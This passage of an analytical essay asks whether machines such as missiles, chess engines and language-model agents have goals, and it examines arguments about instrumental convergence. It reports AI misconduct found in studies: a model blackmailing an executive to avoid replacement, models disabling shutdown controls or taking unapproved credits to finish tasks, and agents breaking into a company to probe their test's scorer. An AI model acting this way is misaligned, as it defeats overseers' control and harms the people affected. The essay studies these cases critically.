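Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the policy generally isn't an agent once it is frozen. This distinction is harder to apply to a language-model agent, an AI system that uses a language model to carry out tasks over many steps. Its internal numbers usually stay fixed while it works, but it can read the results of its earlier actions. If a command begins to do the opposite of what it used to do, the agent may notice and use another. We could say that its policy has changed, or that a single fixed policy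 had always included this response. Either way, it can adapt to the crossed wires, unlike the missile.

An engineer could easily make the missile cope with crossed wires by adding a circuit that checks whether each turn reduces the angle and reverses the signal if it doesn't. The improved missile would pass this version of the test, but it would still have only one goal and no way to plan. The causal test identifies a real difference, but a system can pass it and still be far from general agency. Kenton and colleagues recognise this, and contrast their definition with Ngo's more demanding list, which includes planning, self-awareness and flexibility.

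### Weighing several goals

A system weighs several goals if it gives up some of one to get more of another. To test this, we can make one goal harder to achieve and see whether the system pursues it less. A woman who wants both milk and a quiet evening may go to the shop if it is five minutes away but not if it is an hour away. A heat-seeking missile has no mechanism for making such trade-offs, so if a passenger plane is flying beside the target, the missile does not weigh the risk to the passengers against the value of a hit.

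Having two influences on behaviour isn't enough for general agency, because both can serve the same goal. The steering law that Brighton and Taylor found in Harris' hawks, for example, combines two signals that both help the hawk catch the same animal.

The people who tune a missile weigh several goals, since they want it to hit often, turn smoothly and cost little. Brighton, Thomas and Taylor suggest that a falcon's multiplier could vary because the bird sometimes needs to save effort and at other times to catch its prey quickly, but they found no clear sign of this in their data. A falcon that leaves the lure for a duck has chosen between two targets. To show that it weighed them, an experiment would have to vary the size of the meal or the length of the chase and test whether the choice changed.

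### Forming instrumental subgoals

An *instrumental subgoal* is something a system pursues only because it helps to reach a further goal. Kenton and colleagues test for one by breaking the link between the subgoal and the further goal in their example of the mouse on the ice. The mouse tries to reach the right-hand square only because the cheese is probably there. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to how slippery the ice is. It would still respond to a change in the cheese's location if it could do something about it, so it values the cheese for its own sake.

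Centring the signal is a means to an end only for the missile's engineers. It looks like an instrumental subgoal because it usually leads to a hit, but a missile with its warhead removed still centres the signal just as before. A chess engine behaves more like the mouse. It usually tries to win its opponent's queen, but not when it calculates that taking the queen would allow checkmate.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI language-model agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their test's scorer worked. Knowing how a scorer works is of little use in itself, so this looks like a subgoal for getting a better score. To confirm this, we would need to know whether the agents would have lost interest in the scorer if the score had stopped mattering. Many writers expect capable agents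 to seek power or their own survival as subgoals too.

### Five systems compared

The table shows how the six differences apply to an ordinary thermostat, an early heat-seeking missile, a typical chess engine, a peregrine falcon and a language-model agent of 2026.

| | Thermostat | Missile | Chess engine | Falcon | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses or revises its goal | No | No | No | Yes | Accepts new goals, even in the middle of a task |
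| Uses varied means | No | No | Yes, within chess | Yes | Yes |
| Plans with a world model | No | No | Yes, of the board | Not shown by its steering | To some extent |
| Learns from experience | No | No | Not usually during a game | Yes | Within a task |
| Weighs several goals | No | No | No | Probably | Yes, for example when instructions conflict |
| Forms instrumental subgoals | No | No | Yes, such as winning a piece | Unclear | Apparently |

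Some of these entries are open to argument. A chess engine has only one goal, winning, though it may give points for a safe king and for extra pieces, which can look like separate goals. It uses both to estimate its chance of winning. The entry on planning for the language-model agent is tentative because agents can write out a plan without following it, and the maps that Arghal and colleagues recovered from a model's internal activity were only partly accurate.

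### A scale or a break

In several respects, the differences look like matters of degree. Systems vary in how many ways they have to reach a goal and in how quickly they learn. In Richens and colleagues' theorem, the agent's world model becomes gradually more accurate as the agent handles longer goals. Molina reports that AI researchers increasingly treat agency itself as a matter of degree.

The five systems can't all be ranked on a single scale. The chess engine plans many moves ahead but has only one goal, to win at chess. The falcon can switch goals, but nothing in its steering shows that it plans. Which of the two is more of an agent depends on which ability we care about, so it is better to rate each system on six separate scales.

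There is a better case for a break between systems that take account of what their actions would lead to and systems that don't. Planning and forming instrumental subgoals both require this ability, which also helps a system find new means when the usual ones fail. James meant roughly this when he wrote that, for an intelligent agent, the idea of an end it has not yet reached helps determine what it does. A system that gains this ability is likely to move up several of the scales at once. The break may not be clean, though, since the missile with the extra circuit checks the effect of its last turn but doesn't predict the effect of the next one.

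The early missile and the thermostat are at the bottom of all six scales. Making the missile a better tracker would not necessarily move it up. A modern seeker that recognises the shape of an aircraft and ignores flares is much harder to escape, but it still can't revise its goal, and the missile would still fly into a steel net hung in front of the aircraft.

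## What the missile shows about goals in AI systems

Tegmark's third step is that if a goal best explains a thing's behaviour, that thing has a goal in the narrow sense. The best explanation depends on who is explaining, so the step is safer if it rests on what the missile does. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses an informal rule of this kind for AI, that an agent has goals if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. For example, if a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, we can assume that ice cream is one of its goals. The missile also has a goal by this rule.

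### What one counterexample can do

A heat-seeking missile has a goal in at least one sense, which is enough to refute the claim that no machine can have a goal in any sense. Anyone who refuses to call it a goal will still need another word for what the missile has and an unguided rocket lacks, and Tegmark can restate his warning with that word.

The missile also shows that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. A falling crane shows this too, but a person can escape it by stepping aside. The missile changes course to follow a pilot who turns away, and this steering doesn't require consciousness.

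Step 4 is too strong, because a goal in the narrow sense is not enough to make a machine dangerous. A thermostat has such a goal and is harmless. Removing the missile's warhead would leave its goal unchanged but eliminate most of the danger. A more accurate version of the step is that a goal in the narrow sense, together with enough power to achieve it, can make a machine dangerous whether or not it is conscious. Tegmark would presumably accept this, since he says that we should fear machines' competence.

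A counterexample shows that something is possible, but not that it is likely. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* dismisses the argument that because calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and never took over the world, there is no reason to worry about superhuman AI. Concluding from the missile that advanced AI systems will have dangerous goals would be the same kind of mistake, because both inferences treat a simple device as a guide to very different machines.

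Tegmark draws a similar distinction. As long as people build only "relatively dumb machines", he writes, the question is how much trouble the machines can cause before we learn to align their goals with ours. With a superintelligence, the question would be whether human goals prevail at all. The missile is one of the relatively dumb machines, so we can't learn much from it about the second question.

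### The swift and the missile

In *Will AI Create a New Form of Life?*, a commentary on *Life 3.0*, Richer (2021) accuses Tegmark of confusing the pursuit of a goal with a description by end point. His example is a swift that darts about catching insects until somebody shoots it and it falls to the ground. Unlike the bird's feeding, its fall is not goal-directed, even though we can describe the fall concisely by its direction and end point.

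Richer thinks Tegmark makes this mistake when he attributes a goal to a ray of light. A lifeguard who wants to reach a swimmer quickly will take a certain path, but it doesn't follow that anything taking the same path has the same goal. A lifeguard who wanted more exercise would take a different path, and the light would still take the quickest one. Richer holds that an organism's goal is in the organism itself, but the "goal" of a physical process is only in the mind of the scientist describing it.

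This is a good objection to Tegmark's broad use of the word and to a definition based on which explanation is easier, but it is much weaker against the missile example. If the wind blows the dead swift sideways, it lands somewhere else, whereas a missile blown off course turns back towards the aircraft. We can also disturb the missile's flight and see what it corrects, so we don't have to infer its goal from a single path.

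For Richer, real goal pursuit means that an individual has a built-in goal of its own and keeps "correcting deviations from a path" to it. The missile corrects deviations, and engineers built its goal in, so the only remaining question is whether that goal is the missile's own.

He also finds talk of aligning machines' goals with ours very misleading. He would rather say that machines should do only what we want and not malfunction. But when an early missile follows the sun, every part of it is working. To explain the failure, we have to say what the missile is steering towards and how that differs from what its makers wanted, which is roughly what people mean when they call a machine's goals misaligned.

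### Whether it matters whose goal it is

*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post by the Utrecht University research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that an AI system's goals belong to its makers. People define the range of possibilities a chess program can consider and choose how it searches them. The program itself "has no goals: we have", and using a neural network makes no difference. According to the post, designers may still find it useful to talk as if programs had goals. Davidson similarly explained the missile's movements by its makers' desires.

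Suppose two identical missiles are chasing a pilot, one fired by an enemy and the other fired by accident from his own side. On the makers-only view, only the first missile was fired by someone with the goal of hitting him. That difference matters for deciding whom to blame or whom to ask for a ceasefire, but he should dodge both missiles the same way.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to achieve the goal, and defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, an air force loses some control if its missile turns towards a friendly aircraft, although the missile doesn't gain any. Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control because of AI far less capable than a superintelligence. Step 4 can therefore be true even if every goal belongs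 to a person.

The view that a machine's goals belong only to its makers is also hard to apply to systems that acquire their behaviour in training. The character controlled by the CoinRun network often ran past the coin that the researchers wanted it to get and continued to the end of the level, which was not their goal. A defender of the view could say that reaching the end was nobody's goal, but would still have to predict where the character would run next.

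### Subgoals that a missile doesn't have

Writers on AI risk mostly worry about systems that would protect themselves and gather resources, and a missile does neither. A critic could therefore accept the argument so far and still say that goals in the narrow sense don't lead to such behaviour.

The usual argument that goals do lead to it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two claims. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, the goals it pursues for their own sake. Armstrong, who defends a version of this thesis, observes that nobody expects a cruise missile's trigger to block the explosion because people will die. He asks whether an "ultra-smart bomb" would behave the same way. If the thesis is right, the bomb's intelligence gives us no reason to expect it to spare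 people.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some subgoals help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent can pursue these without feeling any urge to. Bostrom points out that we wouldn't normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

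Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that things such as survival would help agents achieve many different goals. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. The missile shows that something can help a system achieve its goal without the system pursuing it.

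| Subgoal | Would it help the missile reach its target? | Does the missile pursue it? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Yes, until the moment of impact | No, it flies straight through defensive fire |
| Keeping its goal unchanged | Yes, if somebody is about to rewire its seeker | No, it doesn't resist the rewiring |
| Better technology | Yes, a better seeker would ignore flares | No |
| More resources | Yes, more fuel would allow a longer chase | No |

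Bostrom's thesis can explain the last column, because the missile doesn't meet its conditions. The thesis applies to agents with enough intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A missile can't work out that it will need more fuel. His argument about survival also assumes a final goal that extends into the future. The people who fired the missile want a hit in a few seconds' time, but its circuits respond only to the present signal. An agent must also be able to act on the subgoal, and the missile can only turn.

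The missile is therefore not evidence for or against Bostrom's thesis. A modest goal might not keep a more capable agent harmless. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check the count, as long as it had no better use for them. The missile doesn't check whether it has succeeded, because its guidance circuits can't distinguish a hit from a miss.

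Thorstad doubts that even capable agents would pursue these subgoals to a dangerous degree. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank for it because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) likewise argues that an agent may have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that conflict with staying switched on. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe works only if agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently.

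He also disputes a mathematical argument for convergence that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent will end up in one of four states, one of which is being switched off. Being switched off comes first in only a quarter of the possible preference orders among the four, which suggests that most agents would avoid it.

Thorstad replies by replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If there are nine of these states and three others, a Dreamland state ranks first in three quarters of the possible preference orderings. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep for ever. If that seems unlikely, counting possible preferences is a poor way to predict what agents will do. Thorstad also objects that a real agent acts on its own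 preferences, so it doesn't much matter what it would do with different ones.

### Whether current systems pursue such subgoals

An essay published by Human Progress argues that AI systems need not develop a drive for survival. It says that animals have this drive because of natural selection, whereas designers can give an AI system goals that apply only while it is running and that remain subject to further instructions. A chess engine does not resist being rebooted, even when it is about to deliver checkmate. The essay says that today's language models are also completely indifferent to being shut down.

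This seems to conflict with a well-known test from 2025, in which Anthropic's model Claude played an email agent at a fictional company. When an executive planned to replace it, Claude threatened to reveal his extramarital affair. The essay argues that Claude was continuing a story, and that every detail of the scenario pointed towards blackmail. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises a similar objection to a test in which the evaluators Apollo Research told a chatbot to achieve its goal "at all cost" and that nothing else mattered.

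These criticisms are reasonable, because a model that resists shutdown after such instructions may only be following them. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid the problem by giving models ordinary office and computing tasks. In one task, a model had to stop a cloud service from running short of money. It could cut costs and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to disable the controls that would end a training run or shut down the computer the model was using.

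Ten models attempted seven tasks in eight versions each, and attempted each version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rules permitted the shortcut in about 18 of the 86 runs.

Changing the tasks gave better evidence of why the models did this:

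- When the official way to finish the task was open and the rules clearly prohibited the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the official way was blocked, they took it in 37 of 210.
- When the rules permitted a useful shortcut, models took it in about 8 per cent of runs. When it was permitted but useless, they took it in less than 1 per cent.
- Telling the models that success was critical made no difference to the rate.

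The second result resembles Kenton and colleagues' test for an instrumental subgoal, since the models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped with the task. The third result is some evidence that the models weren't acting out a drama, because one would expect higher stakes to make the drama more compelling. The researchers say they can't rule out subtler kinds of role-play.

The tests are also relevant to Thorstad's reply to examples like CoinRun, which is that language models understand instructions and morality much better than such simple systems do. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question is limited evidence of what it will do during a task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts towards finishing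 the task. In 69 of these, the model had opened the relevant rules before acting, although this doesn't prove it understood them.

None of this amounts to a lasting drive for survival or power. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. When they repeated the blocked tasks with the Gemini models, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but a simple reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) warns that a model's choice to keep running in the paper's tests doesn't demonstrate a motive for self-preservation.

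*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation, and for loss of control overall, as "weakly plausible". This label describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. No study gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use. Three of the reviewers are affiliated with Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, so they had no obvious reason to play down the risk.

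The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to dismiss as a product of artificial tests, because the agents attacked a real company, apparently to learn how their own test's scorer worked. Current models probably have no general drive to survive, as the essay says. But some will interfere with shutdown controls when that helps them finish a task, so the essay goes too far in calling them completely indifferent to shutdown.

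Most of these tests concern goals stated in the model's instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which tests whether agents comply with requests to shut down, notes that agents pursuing misaligned goals acquired in training may be more resistant. It also doesn't test whether agents would try to stop the request from being sent. The behaviour that most worries writers on AI risk therefore remains largely untested.

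### The thermostat, the missile and the chess program

Different simple machines help with different parts of the argument.

| Example | What it supports | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A very simple machine can have a goal in the narrow sense | Much power to harm anyone |
| Heat-seeking missile | A machine can be dangerous because of such a goal, without being conscious | Planning and subgoals |
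| Chess program | A machine can plan and form subgoals without being conscious | Any way to act outside the game |

The thermostat is the best example for someone who thinks no machine can have a goal, because it is familiar and harmless, so it won't distract from the point. The missile is better for someone who accepts that machines have goals but thinks machines without consciousness are harmless. Neither will persuade someone who doubts that a machine can find its own means to an end. A chess program is a better example for that person, because it can give up a queen to force checkmate several moves later.

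The chess program also shows that planning isn't enough to produce a drive for survival. According to Responsible Intelligent Systems, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro thought that even a simple chess program might eventually seek more computing power or harm people to win. The Utrecht post argues that this is impossible, because the program's goal has meaning only within its search space. That space includes moving a bishop but not stopping somebody from pulling the plug, which isn't a move in chess.

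This is a good reply about chess programs, but it doesn't cover systems with a wider range of actions. According to the post, a chess program whose strategies extended beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics Omohundro described. The post's only objection is that assuming such a program begs the question. Language-model agents now have this wider range. In Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests, the commands a model could use for its work could also change its shutdown controls.
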